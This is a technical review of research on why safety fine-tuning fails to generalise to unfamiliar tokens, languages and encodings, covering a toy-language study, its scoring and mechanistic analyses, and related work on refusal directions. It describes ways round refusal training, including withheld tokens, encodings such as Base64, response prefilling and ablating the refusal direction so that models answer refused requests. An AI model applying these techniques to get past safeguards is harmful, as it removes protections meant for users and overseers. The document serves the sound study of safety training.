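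The main theorem compares the ideal classifier's margin, which is how far its score lies on the correct side of the boundary between classes, with a limit on how far the accidental overlaps can shift that score. The limit is calculated from the collision graph. If the margin is larger than the limit, the trained classifier labels a string of entirely new symbols correctly with high probability. It may still fail if the overlaps form an unlucky pattern or if some template has too few examples. With two equally common templates and 100 examples, the theorem's allowance for a shortage of examples is about 0.4%.

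In a finite sample, the location of the overlaps matters as well as their number. Two training sets can have the same diversity ρ and the same number of overlaps, but the overlaps may cancel out in one and concentrate on a few symbols in the other, biasing the classifier. A larger alphabet makes this bias less likely on average but does not rule it out. Weaker regularisation (a smaller penalty on large weights) increases the ideal margin but also loosens the limit on the shift, so it does not reliably solve the problem. Guan and Bradic's experiments used one-layer transformers on synthetic tasks, and the unmodified versions again needed large samples.

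This theory would apply to refusal if the rule for unsafe inputs were a template, such as "refuse whenever the two task tokens are identical". A model could then correctly refuse Q Q without having learned what Q does. Jain and colleagues' rule instead relies on arbitrary lists of which task tokens are unsafe with which text, and no relation between symbols places Q on either list. If a model refused inputs containing Q, this could show at most a tendency to refuse unfamiliar tokens, which might be useful but is not evidence that the model recognised an unsafe request.

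### New languages, encodings, words and phrasings

A language that is common in pretraining but absent from the refusal data corresponds to a withheld symbol, which is the comparison Jain and colleagues intend. How well the comparison holds depends on how well the model understands the language. If pretraining contained only a few pages of it, a failure to refuse may be a failure to understand, much as with a never-seen symbol.

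An encoding such as Base64 also counts as withheld if the model can decode it. The test then involves recombination too, because the letters and digits are familiar but the string that encodes a particular request is probably new. To a model that cannot decode it, the request is effectively a string of never-seen symbols.

New words seldom produce never-seen tokens in a deployed model, because the tokenizer splits them into familiar pieces. Lazić and colleagues imitated this with new names made of several letters, each of which had appeared in training. Their models did well on names of familiar lengths but less well on names one letter longer, which they often cut short. Embedding collapse did not cause this error, but a model that shortens a name could still answer about the wrong thing. A coined word also has no meaning to a model unless the prompt explains it or its parts suggest one.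 If the prompt defines the word, the model may be able to comply, and the refusal test becomes informative again.

A new phrasing is recombined if the refusal data contain all of its words in other arrangements. If it uses a synonym missing from those data, it contains a withheld symbol, as an input with K does. Rewording a request often both rearranges familiar words and introduces a missing synonym, and someone without access to the refusal data cannot tell which change made the refusal fail.

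## Training the model to refuse and testing it on withheld symbols

Jain and colleagues trained a small model on their artificial language and then taught it to refuse, using three training methods at two learning rates each. All six models refuse almost every familiar unsafe input. When one of the two task tokens is a withheld one, reported compliance rates range from 92.3% to 100%. The meaning of these rates depends on how the team scored the outputs, which the paper only partly explains.

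### The model and its training

The model is minGPT, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's compact open implementation of the GPT design. It has about three million weights and six transformer blocks. Each block contains six attention heads, which pass information between positions in the string, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a pair of layers that processes each position separately. The model represents each position as a list of 192 numbers, which the MLP expands to 768 and then reduces to 192 again.

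Pretraining and instruction training form a single run of 100,000 steps with 512 items per step, about 51 million items in all. At first the model mostly learns to predict text tokens, which teaches it the grammar. The emphasis then shifts gradually to output tokens, which teach it what each task token does. Jain and colleagues found that the gradual shift stabilised training. The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, peaks at 0.001 after a warm-up of 10,000 steps and then falls to 0.000001. The run takes just over eight hours on one graphics card.

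Safety fine-tuning adds 10,000 steps. The learning rate starts at 1e-4 or 1e-5 and falls to 1e-7 by the end. Even the higher starting rate is only a tenth of the earlier peak, but safety fine-tuning makes up one training step in eleven, a far larger share than in a model such as Olmo 3. A general shortage of refusal training is therefore unlikely to explain a failure on withheld tokens.

### Three training objectives

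Each item in safety fine-tuning has an input, a preferred response and a less preferred one. For a safe input, the preferred response is the transformed text and the less preferred one is a row of null tokens. For an unsafe input, the preference is reversed. In the toy language, for example, the preferred response to the unsafe input D D z y w x is a a a a, and the less preferred one is x w y z.

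All three training methods use the cross-entropy loss, written ℓ, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right symbol. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, and a probability of 0.001 gives a loss of about 6.9. If yᵖ is the preferred response, yˡ the less preferred one, ℓθ the loss of the model in training and ℓ₀ the loss of the model as it was before safety fine-tuning, the objectives are:

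```
Supervised:  minimise  ℓθ(yᵖ)
Unlearning:  minimise  ℓθ(yᵖ) − γ·ℓθ(yˡ)
DPO:         maximise  log σ( β·[ℓ₀(yᵖ) − ℓθ(yᵖ)] − γ·[ℓ₀(yˡ) − ℓθ(yˡ)] )
```

Each is an average over the training items. The function σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weights β and γ are fixed.

Supervised safety fine-tuning raises the probability of the preferred response and doesn't use the less preferred one. Unlearning also lowers the probability of the less preferred response, yˡ, because a higher loss on it reduces the total. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does much the same but measures both changes relative to the model before safety fine-tuning. The first bracket grows as the preferred response becomes more probable, and the second shrinks as the other response becomes less probable.

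Suppose that a model at first gives each null token a probability of 0.001 on some unsafe input and each symbol of the transformed text a probability of 0.99, and that training exchanges the two. The average values per symbol are then:

| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the null tokens | 6.91 | 0.01 |
| Loss on the transformed text | 0.01 | 6.91 |
| Supervised objective (lower is better) | 6.91 | 0.01 |
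| Unlearning objective with γ = 0.1 (lower is better) | 6.91 | −0.68 |
| DPO value of σ with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.01 (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.68 |

At this point supervised fine-tuning can barely improve its objective further, but unlearning can keep improving its own by making the transformed text less probable. If that probability falls from 0.001 to 0.000001, the unlearning objective drops by another 0.69. It has no lower limit, which is a good reason to keep γ small. With DPO, the gain from further training shrinks as the model's preference grows, because σ flattens out.

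Jain and colleagues chose β and γ so that the models came close to 100% accuracy on familiar safe and unsafe inputs. For unlearning, γ is 0.1 at the higher learning rate and 0.01 at the lower. For DPO, which normally has a single weight for both brackets, β is 0.1 at both rates, while γ is 0.01 at the higher and 0.002 at the lower. Because γ changes with the learning rate, comparing the two rates does not isolate the effect of the learning rate, except under supervised fine-tuning, which has neither weight.

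The methods also differ in which outputs follow unsafe inputs during training. Ordinary training calculates the loss for each output symbol given the earlier symbols of that response. Supervised fine-tuning therefore trains the model on unsafe inputs followed by null tokens, but never by the start of a transformation. Unlearning and DPO use both the null response and the transformation, so they also train the model to break off a transformation it has begun. This difference may explain many of the results below.

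### Results

The results below are percentages of output symbols. "Null" is the share of null tokens, and "transformed" is the compliance rate.

| Method | Learning rate | Safe: transformed | Unsafe: null | Unsafe: transformed | Mixed tasks: transformed | Mixed text: transformed | One withheld token: transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | 1e-4 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 5.0 | 27.1 | 98.3 | 98.5 |
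| Unlearning | 1e-5 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 31.2 | 51.2 | 95.2 | 92.3 |
| DPO | 1e-4 | 98.6 | 99.6 | 11.8 | 31.5 | 97.2 | 96.1 |
| DPO | 1e-5 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 40.7 | 56.1 | 93.5 | 93.6 |
| Supervised | 1e-4 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 51.6 | 88.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Supervised | 1e-5 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 72.8 | 92.5 | 100 | 100 |

On inputs like those in training, all six models produce null tokens 99.6% to 100% of the time when the input is unsafe. They also rarely over-refuse, transforming at least 98.6% of symbols correctly when the input is safe. Testing only on such inputs would give a developer no reason to prefer one method to another.

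With the withheld token, the model almost always complies instead of refusing. After supervised fine-tuning, compliance is 100% at both learning rates. After DPO or unlearning, it is between 92.3% and 98.5%, and it is higher at the higher learning rate, so raising the rate gave no extra protection here. At face value, these are cases of mismatched generalisation.

Scores on mixed text, which combines material from safe-dominant and unsafe-dominant nodes, are similar, from 93.5% to 100%. A model that refused only the unsafe part would score near 50% if the two parts were about equally long, so the models evidently transform most of the unsafe part too.

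The choice of method matters most for mixed tasks, where one task token is safe with the text and the other is unsafe. Compliance ranges from 27.1% for unlearning at the higher learning rate to 92.5% for supervised fine-tuning at the lower rate. Jain and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning is the easiest method to attack, which holds in every test in the table. They also call mixed text and withheld tokens the strongest attacks, though which of the two is stronger depends on the method and the learning rate.

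### Two columns that cannot describe the same outputs

The null-token and compliance rates for familiar unsafe inputs cannot both describe what the model writes when left to itself. A symbol cannot be both a null token and part of the transformed text, so the two rates would then total at most 100%, but they total more in all six rows. Supervised fine-tuning at the lower learning rate, for example, yields 100.0% null tokens and 72.8% compliance. The lowest total, from unlearning at the higher learning rate, is 104.9%.

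The paper does not explain how Jain and colleagues computed the compliance column. They define accuracy as the number of output symbols that match the right answer, but do not say whether the model predicted each symbol from its own earlier outputs or from the correct earlier symbols, supplied by the experimenter. The second method, called teacher forcing, is how such models usually train, and evaluation code often reuses it because it is fast.

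Teacher forcing would resolve the contradiction, because both rates could then be high. To measure null tokens, the software would give the model the unsafe input followed by null tokens, and the model would add another. To measure compliance, the software would give it the same input followed by part of the transformed text, and the model might continue the transformation. In the toy language, a model that answers D D z y w x with a a a a on its own might still write y if the software had already supplied x w.

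The differences between methods fit this explanation. The model complies with familiar unsafe inputs most often after supervised fine-tuning, which never shows it a transformation it should stop partway through. It complies least often after unlearning, which penalises it for continuing such a transformation, and DPO falls in between.

Another possibility is that the compliance figures come from a wider set of unsafe inputs, for example with text from all four grammars. Jain and colleagues say that they measured null tokens on unsafe inputs from the same distribution as safety fine-tuning, but they do not say this about the compliance figures. Stronger methods might also refuse more of these wider inputs, so the order of the methods does not show which explanation is right. Teacher forcing is the likelier explanation, but it remains a guess until someone confirms the procedure, most obviously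 by checking the code that Jain and colleagues have released.

### What this does to the withheld-token figures

If the team also used teacher forcing to score the withheld-token test, the compliance rates could overstate how often a free-running model fails to refuse. Every training response that begins with a null token consists entirely of null tokens, so a free-running model that begins with one might write nothing else. Under teacher forcing, the software would replace that first null token with the correct symbol, and the model might then transform the rest. The response would be scored as nearly full compliance, even though the model would have refused the request when running freely.

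The first output symbol allows a check, since no earlier output exists to help the model with it. The strings have 15 to 25 symbols. If they average 20, the first symbol makes up about 5% of the output, so a model that began every answer with a null token could score at most about 95%. A score above that means that some answers must have begun correctly:

| Method | Learning rate | Compliance with one withheld token | Answers that must have begun correctly, even under teacher forcing |
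|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | both | 100% | nearly all |
| Unlearning | 1e-4 | 98.5% | at least about 70% |
| DPO | 1e-4 | 96.1% | at least about 22% |
| DPO | 1e-5 | 93.6% | possibly none |
| Unlearning | 1e-5 | 92.3% | possibly none |

These worst cases assume that every error fell on the first symbol where possible. The result for supervised fine-tuning still holds under either way of scoring. Even if Jain and colleagues rounded 99.5% up to 100%, at most a tenth of the answers could have begun with a null token. For unlearning at the higher learning rate, most answers must also have begun correctly. The two results at the lower learning rate are much less secure, because a model that refused every withheld-token request when generating on its own could have produced them.

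Some evidence suggests that the first output symbol is usually wrong too. Jain and colleagues examined the models' internal activity at the last text token, where the model predicts that symbol, and found that it looked much the same for inputs with a withheld token as for safe inputs. But they analysed only successful attacks, so the finding does not show how many answers began with a null token.

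The same problem could affect the mixed-task results. All of them, including the 92.5% for supervised fine-tuning, are below 95%, so under teacher forcing a model could achieve any of these scores without starting a single answer with a transformed symbol.

If the evaluation did use teacher forcing, it also combined two of the weaknesses that Wei and colleagues distinguish. The withheld token makes the input unlike those used in refusal training, and the correct earlier symbols act much like forcing the response to begin with "Sure, here is". A high score would show that the two together defeat refusal, but not how much the withheld token contributes by itself.

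### Fewer refusals with a withheld token than with a safe one

In the mixed tasks, one task token in an unsafe request is replaced. After unlearning at the higher learning rate, compliance is 27.1% when the replacement is a token the model was trained to treat as safe with this text, and 98.5% when it is a withheld token with the same meaning as a familiar one. For DPO, the figures are 31.5% and 96.1%. One might expect the reverse, because the remaining token points to refusal in both cases, and a token known to be safe is some evidence that the model should answer, while refusal training provides no evidence about a withheld token.

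Jain and colleagues do not discuss this comparison. Several explanations are possible, and none has direct support from an experiment.

The model may not treat the safe token as clearly safe. Six of the ten familiar task tokens are safe only with safe-dominant text, so they also appeared in requests that the model was trained to refuse, whereas a withheld token never did. Of the 64 mixed combinations of task pair and text type, 24 use pairs whose target in refusal training was always null tokens, 24 use pairs whose target was always a transformation, and 16 use pairs that never occur there. A model that relied only on the task tokens would therefore comply with between 37.5% and 62.5% of a test set that sampled the combinations evenly. The results for DPO and unlearning fall inside this range at the lower learning rate but below it at the higher rate, so the history of the tokens cannot fully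 explain them.

The two tests may also use different text. When Jain and colleagues report results separately for the two types of text, they include the mixed-task test for both types but the withheld-token test only for safe-dominant text. The percentages in the main table may come from the same selection, though the paper does not say so. With safe-dominant text, only two of the ten familiar task tokens are unsafe, so a model could learn to answer unless it recognises one of those two, and it would then answer when given a withheld token.

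The extra term in unlearning and DPO is a third possible explanation. It lowers the probability of the transformed text, but only on inputs made of familiar task tokens. The effect could carry over to mixed tasks, which use the same tokens in new pairs, but not to a token that never appeared in refusal training. Supervised fine-tuning has no such term, and its gap between the two tests is much smaller, at 11.9 percentage points for the higher learning rate and 7.5 for the lower. Unlearning and DPO have gaps of 71.4 and 64.6 points at the higher rate. This explanation would be especially natural if the test used teacher forcing, because it would then measure whether the model breaks off a transformation, which is what the extra term trains it to do.

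An experimenter could separate these possibilities by making two versions of each unsafe item, for both types of text, with the same task token replaced by a safe token in one version and a withheld token in the other. Letting the model generate its own output freely would show whether the gap depends on the scoring.

### Which controls are there, and which are missing

The model's high accuracy on familiar safe inputs shows that it did not simply learn to refuse everything. Jain and colleagues also plot its performance on safe, unsafe and attack inputs before safety fine-tuning, for comparison. Three different methods all produce high compliance with a withheld token, so the result does not depend on the details of one objective.

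The paper reports no repeated runs with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. With 1,000 test items, sampling gives a standard error of at most about 1.6 percentage points, too small to explain the difference between 92.3% and 98.5% for unlearning. But results can also vary between training runs that differ only in their seed, so one run of each kind can't show whether the higher learning rate, the larger γ or chance produced the difference. The gap between familiar and withheld tokens is large enough that changing the seed is unlikely to remove it, at least for supervised fine-tuning.

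The table does not give the share of null tokens for the withheld-token test, so the symbols on which the model did not comply (up to 7.7%) could be refusals or mistakes. Results for safe requests with a withheld token would help distinguish the two, but the paper reports none. The model did not practise the withheld tokens during the 10,000 steps of further training, so it may have become slightly worse at them. If it transformed only 93% of symbols correctly in safe requests, then 92.3% in unsafe ones would be nearly full compliance.

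The description of the withheld-token test also gives little detail on how the items were made. One of the two task tokens comes from the withheld pair, and for at least one analysis the researchers made the item by altering an unsafe one, which suggests that the other token was unsafe. The request is unsafe in the intended sense only if the withheld token's familiar synonym is also unsafe with that text. With safe-dominant text, this is true only if the synonym is one of the two tokens that are unsafe with both types of text. Otherwise the request is equivalent to a mixed task, which refusal training never covered, and complying breaks no rule the model was taught.

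It is also unclear whether a withheld token and its synonym are synonyms in all four grammars. If K and D had the same meaning in the grammar used for refusal training but different meanings in the others, the model would be more likely to store them separately, and refusal would be less likely to spread from one to the other. Real translations of a word usually agree across many contexts, so such a test would be harder than the case it is meant to imitate.

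Jain and colleagues always left two tokens out of refusal training entirely. They did not add a withheld token to a small share of the refusal data to see how many examples would close the gap. Zhang and colleagues found such a threshold for reasoning by varying their pretraining data, and a similar procedure would work here.

The paper also does not report how the models respond to text from the three grammars that safety fine-tuning left out. A withheld token gives the model a familiar operation under a new name, whereas in another grammar a familiar task token can name a different operation. If the models answered prompts with withheld tokens but refused prompts where a familiar token named a different operation, that would be good evidence that they had learned to refuse based on the symbol and not the operation.

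## What changes inside the model

Jain and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures in the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each position between input and output. In their account, safety fine-tuning makes a small change to the weights that mainly affects unsafe inputs, moving their activations away from those of safe inputs. This change barely affects an input with a withheld token, so the input's activations stay close to the safe ones and the model answers it.

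### Two clusters of activations

Most of the analysis concerns the first of the two MLP layers in each transformer block. For each test input, Jain and colleagues average the layer's activations over the positions where the model predicts the first q output symbols. They then take the mean of these averages over all safe inputs, μS, and over all unsafe inputs, μU. For a single input with averaged activation a, they compare its distances to the two means:

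```
τ = (distance from a to μU) − (distance from a to μS)
```

The measure, τ, is positive when the activation lies nearer the safe mean and negative when it lies nearer the unsafe mean. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the means were (2, 0) for safe inputs and (2, 2) for unsafe ones. An activation at (2, 0.5) is 1.5 from the unsafe mean and 0.5 from the safe mean, so τ is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The value of τ is 2 at the safe mean and −2 at the unsafe mean.

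After safety fine-tuning, safe and unsafe inputs form separate clusters, most clearly in the deeper layers. The gap in average τ is wider after DPO and unlearning than after supervised fine-tuning, and with DPO it is wider at the higher learning rate.

Doubling every activation would double τ without separating the clusters any better, so τ should be checked against other measures. Jain and colleagues also used k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into groups without using their labels. In the later layers it largely recovered the safe and unsafe groups, especially after DPO and unlearning. The Fisher criterion, which divides the variation between clusters by the variation within them, also rose after safety fine-tuning.

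The value of q is a more serious concern. With q = 1, the average covers only one position, before the model has written anything. With a larger q, it also covers positions that hold output symbols, where a null token will produce different activations from a transformed symbol regardless of what the model has computed about safety. Jain and colleagues set q to 1 when they study the shape of the clusters, but they don't give its value for the main comparison.

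To describe the shape, they use the covariance matrix, a table of how much each number in the activation varies across inputs and how the numbers vary together. Here is a two-dimensional case:

```
| 5  4 |
| 4  5 |
```

This matrix describes a cloud of points stretched along a diagonal, with a variance of 9 along the diagonal and 1 across it. The two variances are the matrix's singular values, and their sum, 10, is its nuclear norm. The diagonal therefore accounts for 90% of the total variance, compared with 50% for any direction in a round cloud.

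In the last block of the model trained with DPO, the top direction accounts for about 62% of the unsafe cluster's spread but only 12% of the safe cluster's. The unsafe share grows during training, while the safe cluster hardly changes shape. This is probably because all unsafe inputs require the same next symbol, whereas the activation for a safe input has to carry information about which of many symbols comes next.

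### The weight change

Jain and colleagues define the weight change, ΔW, as a layer's weights after safety fine-tuning minus its weights before. A layer's weights form a matrix, which turns one list of numbers into another. In two dimensions, they might be:

```
W before = | 1  1 |        ΔW = | 0   0 |
           | 0  0 |             | 1  −1 |
```

The old weights turn an input (x, y) into (x + y, 0). Every output lies on the horizontal axis, which is the column space of this matrix, the set of outputs it can produce. The change turns the same input into (0, x − y), which lies on the vertical axis, where the old weights can never put anything. After training, the layer adds the two results:

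| Input to the layer | Old output | Added by ΔW | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe: (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Unsafe: (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Unsafe, with a withheld token: (1.1, 0.9) | (2, 0) | (0, 0.2) | (2, 0.2) |

The old weights gave all three inputs the same output. The weight change depends only on the difference between x and y, so it changes the output for the familiar unsafe input but not for the safe one.

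In the trained models, ΔW is a sum of many such components. Each has an input direction v, a strength σ and an output direction u. The component measures how far the input points along v, multiplies the result by σ and adds that much of u to the output. The example has one component, with v along (1, −1) and u along the vertical axis.

Jain and colleagues first examined where the outputs go by computing the sine of the angle between each u in the last two blocks and the column space of the old weights. The sine is 0 when u lies inside that space and 1 when u is perpendicular to it. The sines were large after all three training methods.

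The large sines are weak evidence by themselves, because the layer's shape makes them likely. Its old weights turn 192 numbers into 768, so they can reach at most 192 of 768 dimensions. A random direction would have about three quarters of its squared length outside the column space, which gives a sine of about 0.87. The comparison with a control is more informative. Jain and colleagues trained another copy of the model further on following instructions, with no refusals, and its weight change lay less far outside the old column space. They also found large sines in the second MLP layer, which turns 768 numbers into 192 and so can reach all 192 output dimensions. In that layer, "outside" means only that the old weights made little use of a direction, because the analysis ignores the last 1% of their squared strength.

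They then tested which inputs the change affects most. They scaled all inputs to the layer to the same length and, for each of the 15 strongest components, multiplied σ by how far each input pointed along v. The results were large for unsafe inputs and close to zero for safe ones, and the contrast was sharper after stronger training. A subset of the layer's 768 neurons, those whose weight changes align most closely with the top v, accounts for much of the effect.

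This specialisation follows fairly directly from how training works. In plain gradient descent, each training item changes a layer's weights by an error signal multiplied by the item's input to that layer. Before safety fine-tuning, the model already transformed safe inputs correctly, so they produced small error signals, while unsafe inputs produced large ones because the model answered them when it should have refused. The total change in the weights therefore consists mostly of components that respond to the unsafe training inputs. Jain and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which rescales these steps but starts from the same error signals.

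### Sensitivity to small changes

Local Lipschitzness measures how fast a function's output can change when its input moves slightly from a given point. The function f(x, y) = 3x + 4y has gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, so a step of 0.01 changes f by at most 0.05. For a curved function, this maximum rate differs from point to point.

Jain and colleagues took the score the model gives its most probable first output symbol and calculated the length of that score's gradient with respect to the input embeddings. After safety fine-tuning, this length fell for unsafe inputs and rose for safe ones. The fall was greater with DPO and unlearning. The researchers attribute this to the preferred output being the same null token for every unsafe input, so the model's output doesn't have to depend on the input's details.

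They also infer that lower sensitivity makes attacks harder to find, and the stronger methods did resist most attacks better. But the measure tracks only the top score, while the model's choice depends on the difference between the null token's score and those of other tokens. Another token's score could rise while the top one stays flat. The measure also uses only the slope at the starting embedding, which need not predict the effect of replacing D with K, since K's embedding is entirely different and far from D's.

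### Why a withheld token escapes

Jain and colleagues repeated all three analyses on successful attacks. Activations for inputs with a withheld token lie much closer to the safe cluster than those for ordinary unsafe inputs, and k-means separates them poorly from safe ones. The components of ΔW respond to them about as weakly as to safe inputs. Sensitivity also moves towards the safe values without fully reaching them. In the two-dimensional example, the withheld input adds only 0.2 on the vertical axis, so its output stays close to the safe mean.

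As the attack appends more embeddings, from one to ten, the activations move steadily towards the safe cluster. The model complies with mixed tasks less often after DPO, and their activations remain further from that cluster.

Part of this account only restates that the model failed to refuse. At the position where the model chooses its first output symbol, a late layer has to distinguish inputs that lead to a null token from inputs that lead to a transformation. If the analysis keeps only attacks that produced a transformation, their late activations should resemble those of other inputs that produce one, under almost any refusal mechanism. The same problem applies to the appended embeddings, because the attacker adjusts them until the forbidden output becomes probable.

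The weight analysis examines what enters the layer and shows that, in the last two blocks, an input with a withheld token already lacks the feature that ΔW responds to. The failure therefore begins earlier in the network, but the paper does not identify where. Safety fine-tuning also changed the earlier blocks, and each of them could have failed to respond to the withheld token.

The account also does not explain why K and D produce different activations when they name the same mapping and the rest of the request is identical. The model may store the two tokens separately without ever forming a shared representation of the operation. Or it may form one only after the point at which refusal training became tied to D. An experimenter could test this by running the model on both versions of a request and copying the activations for D into the run with K, one layer at a time. The first layer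 at which refusal returns would show where the difference between the two versions begins to affect refusal. Comparing K and D before safety fine-tuning would also help, because their similarity at that stage could predict whether refusal will carry over. Jain and colleagues report neither experiment.

### Scaling the weight change

An intervention provides more direct evidence than a comparison of activations. Jain and colleagues built a series of models with the weights

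```
W(α) = W before + α·ΔW
```

for ten values of α from 0 to 1.5. At 0 this is the model before safety fine-tuning, at 1 it is the safety-tuned model, and above 1 it exaggerates the change. They write the formula for one matrix, but they presumably scaled all the weights together, since α = 1 would not otherwise recover the safety-tuned model.

As α increased, the safe and unsafe clusters moved further apart and their sensitivities diverged. After supervised fine-tuning, α values above 1 also made the model more resistant to attacks, with little loss of accuracy on safe inputs. Jain and colleagues did not see this pattern after DPO or unlearning.

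The two-dimensional example shows how scaling the weight change might help. Suppose the model refuses whenever the second output number exceeds 1. For an unsafe input of (1.4, 0.6), the weight change contributes only 0.8, so the model answers. Scaling the weight change by α = 1.5 raises this to 1.2, and the model refuses. For a safe input of (1, 1), the weight change contributes nothing at any α. The gains from scaling after supervised fine-tuning therefore suggest that the weight change affects some attack inputs, but too weakly to cause a refusal.

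The paper doesn't explain why the other methods don't benefit. Supervised training may move the weights in a useful direction but not far enough, while the extra term in DPO and unlearning may already have pushed the weights about as far as they can go in that direction.

Two further experiments fit this explanation. As Jain and colleagues gradually moved the weights of a supervised model towards those of one trained by unlearning, attacks succeeded less often, while accuracy on safe inputs stayed about the same. They also took the weight change produced by a stronger method and added it to a supervised model, which had similar benefits.

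These interventions show that the weight change as a whole controls refusal, but they do not test the proposed mechanism in a single layer. Testing it would require removing only the components of ΔW that respond to unsafe inputs and checking whether refusal disappears.

### Checks on Llama

Jain and colleagues looked for the same patterns in two of Meta's open models, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, each paired with its chat version. They wrote about 50 prompts by hand and used GPT-4 to expand them to 500 safe and 500 unsafe ones, 100 of which they used for evaluation. Each prompt combines an operation with an object, such as "write" with "story" or "steal" with "money".

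Unlike their pretrained versions, the chat models separate safe and unsafe prompts into clusters. In Llama-2, the weight change lies largely outside the column space of the original weights. Activations differ more between the two versions for unsafe prompts than for safe ones, and this difference increases with depth. Increasing the scale of Llama-2's weight change from 0 to 1.5 widens the gap between clusters.

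None of these comparisons isolates safety training. Meta did not release a version of Llama-2 with instruction fine-tuning alone, so Jain and colleagues had to subtract the pretrained weights from the chat weights. The difference includes everything the model learned about answering questions and following a conversation. A pretrained model has not been trained to refuse or comply, so the new clusters could partly reflect a general ability to respond to instructions.

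The Llama checks also cover only ordinary safe and unsafe prompts. They support the claim that fine-tuned models separate the two, but not the claim that models fail to refuse unfamiliar inputs because those inputs resemble safe ones.

### A single refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported a simpler intervention on real models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, running each on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They subtracted the mean harmless activation from the mean harmful one at every layer and at several positions after the end of the user's text, then chose the difference that best controlled refusal on a separate validation set.

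To remove a direction r of length 1 from an activation a, they subtract the part of a that points along it:

```
a without r = a − (a·r)·r
```

If r is the vertical direction (0, 1), removing it turns the unsafe activation (2, 2) into (2, 0), its value before safety fine-tuning. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer and position, and the models then answered many requests they had refused. When they added the direction at one layer, the models refused harmless requests, including one for the health benefits of yoga.

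This is stronger causal evidence than the cluster analysis, and it comes from much larger models. It also supports the idea that refusal depends on shifting activations in a small number of directions. But the refusal direction runs from one cluster to the other, so it need not coincide with the direction that accounts for 62% of the spread within the unsafe cluster.

Later studies found more than one direction that controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) trained sets of up to five perpendicular directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. Any mixture of the directions in a set also controls refusal, as long as none has a negative weight. These mixtures form a *concept cone*, which in two dimensions would be the quarter-plane between two arrows.

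*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. The directions for safety refusals were more like one another than like the directions for refusing requests that were too vague or beyond the model's abilities. Yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. The paper's explanation is that the directions share a core of internal features, while other features affect the style of the refusal. The artificial language has one null token and one reason for refusing, so it cannot reproduce this variety.

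Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) challenge the idea of a specialised weight change more directly in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They studied five Llama and Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters. For some tests, they took pretrained models and trained them only on safe responses, which partly avoids the problem of the missing Llama checkpoint. They then fine-tuned the models on either mathematics or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each new update that lay along the main directions of the earlier safety change.

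Those directions made both harmful training and mathematics training more effective than randomly chosen directions did, which suggests that they are not specific to safety. Safety-specific directions should matter more for harmful training than for mathematics. Removing the directions from an update that mixed the two kinds of training reduced both harmfulness and mathematical accuracy. The activations for two sets of harmful prompts sometimes had less in common with each other than with those for mathematics problems.

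These results are compatible with a refusal direction. Two clouds of points can both stretch horizontally but sit at different heights. They would look nearly identical on a measure of their main directions, even though the vertical direction separates them. Ponkshe and colleagues also did not repeat the test of which inputs engage ΔW. But their findings make it doubtful that safety training in a real model leaves a weight change as separate from other learning as the one in the artificial language appears to be.

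### Recognising harm without refusing

Jain and colleagues conclude that the model processes a successful attack as if it were safe. This could mean that the model fails to represent the request as unsafe, or that it represents the request as unsafe and answers anyway. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence for the second possibility in three Llama and Qwen chat models.

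The model's activations followed harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction, and refusal at the end of the fixed formatting that comes after it, just before the model answers. At the first position, activations for harmful requests that the model answered were closer to those for harmful requests it refused. At the second, they were closer to those for harmless requests it answered.

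Zhao and colleagues tested whether the harmfulness and refusal directions were separate causes by giving the model harmless instructions, each followed by a question about whether the instruction could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction tended to make the model agree that it could. Pushing them along the refusal direction made the model start refusing without changing its judgement of the instruction. It still answered "No", which is the form a refusal takes in this test.

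The interpretation of the clusters in the artificial language depends on where Jain and colleagues measured activations. Their printed sample has a separator between the text and the output, but they describe the last text token as the place where the model predicts the first output symbol. If they measured activations at the separator, closeness to safe inputs may mean only that the model was about to answer. Comparing activations at the two positions would help test this.

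A real language model is trained on text about harm throughout pretraining, so it can have a concept of harm before refusal training begins. In the artificial grammar, "unsafe" is an arbitrary label that first appears in safety fine-tuning. A model trained on the grammar could therefore fail to refuse a withheld token because it never learned to apply the label to that token, while a real model might recognise a translated request as harmful and still answer.

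Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three chat models in 23 languages in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They computed a harmfulness direction from the models' activations in ten languages with plenty of training data, then scored prompts in other languages by how far their activations pointed along it. In most languages, a harmful prompt outscored a harmless one more than 85% of the time, including in several cases where the model rarely refused. But harmful prompts scored lower in languages with little training data. Adding more of the direction to the activations restored many refusals, though the models still answered some prompts.

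In the two-dimensional example, this input receives 0.8, but refusal requires more than 1, so the information is present but too weak to trigger a refusal. Jain and colleagues report that the weight change has no noticeable effect on successful attacks, but it could still have a small one. Comparing safe and unsafe requests that both contain K could test this. If the unsafe ones still engaged ΔW slightly more, the model would have carried over some of what it learned about D.

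The evidence from other languages is less uniform than that study's title suggests. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) measured how well harmful and harmless prompts separate in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using a silhouette score that is higher for tighter and more distinct clusters. The score was 0.356 for English, where the model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests, compared with 0.065 for Tajik, with 92.0% compliance, and 0.046 for Bashkir, with 87.9%. This looks more like the result in the artificial language, where failed refusals go with poorly separated activations.

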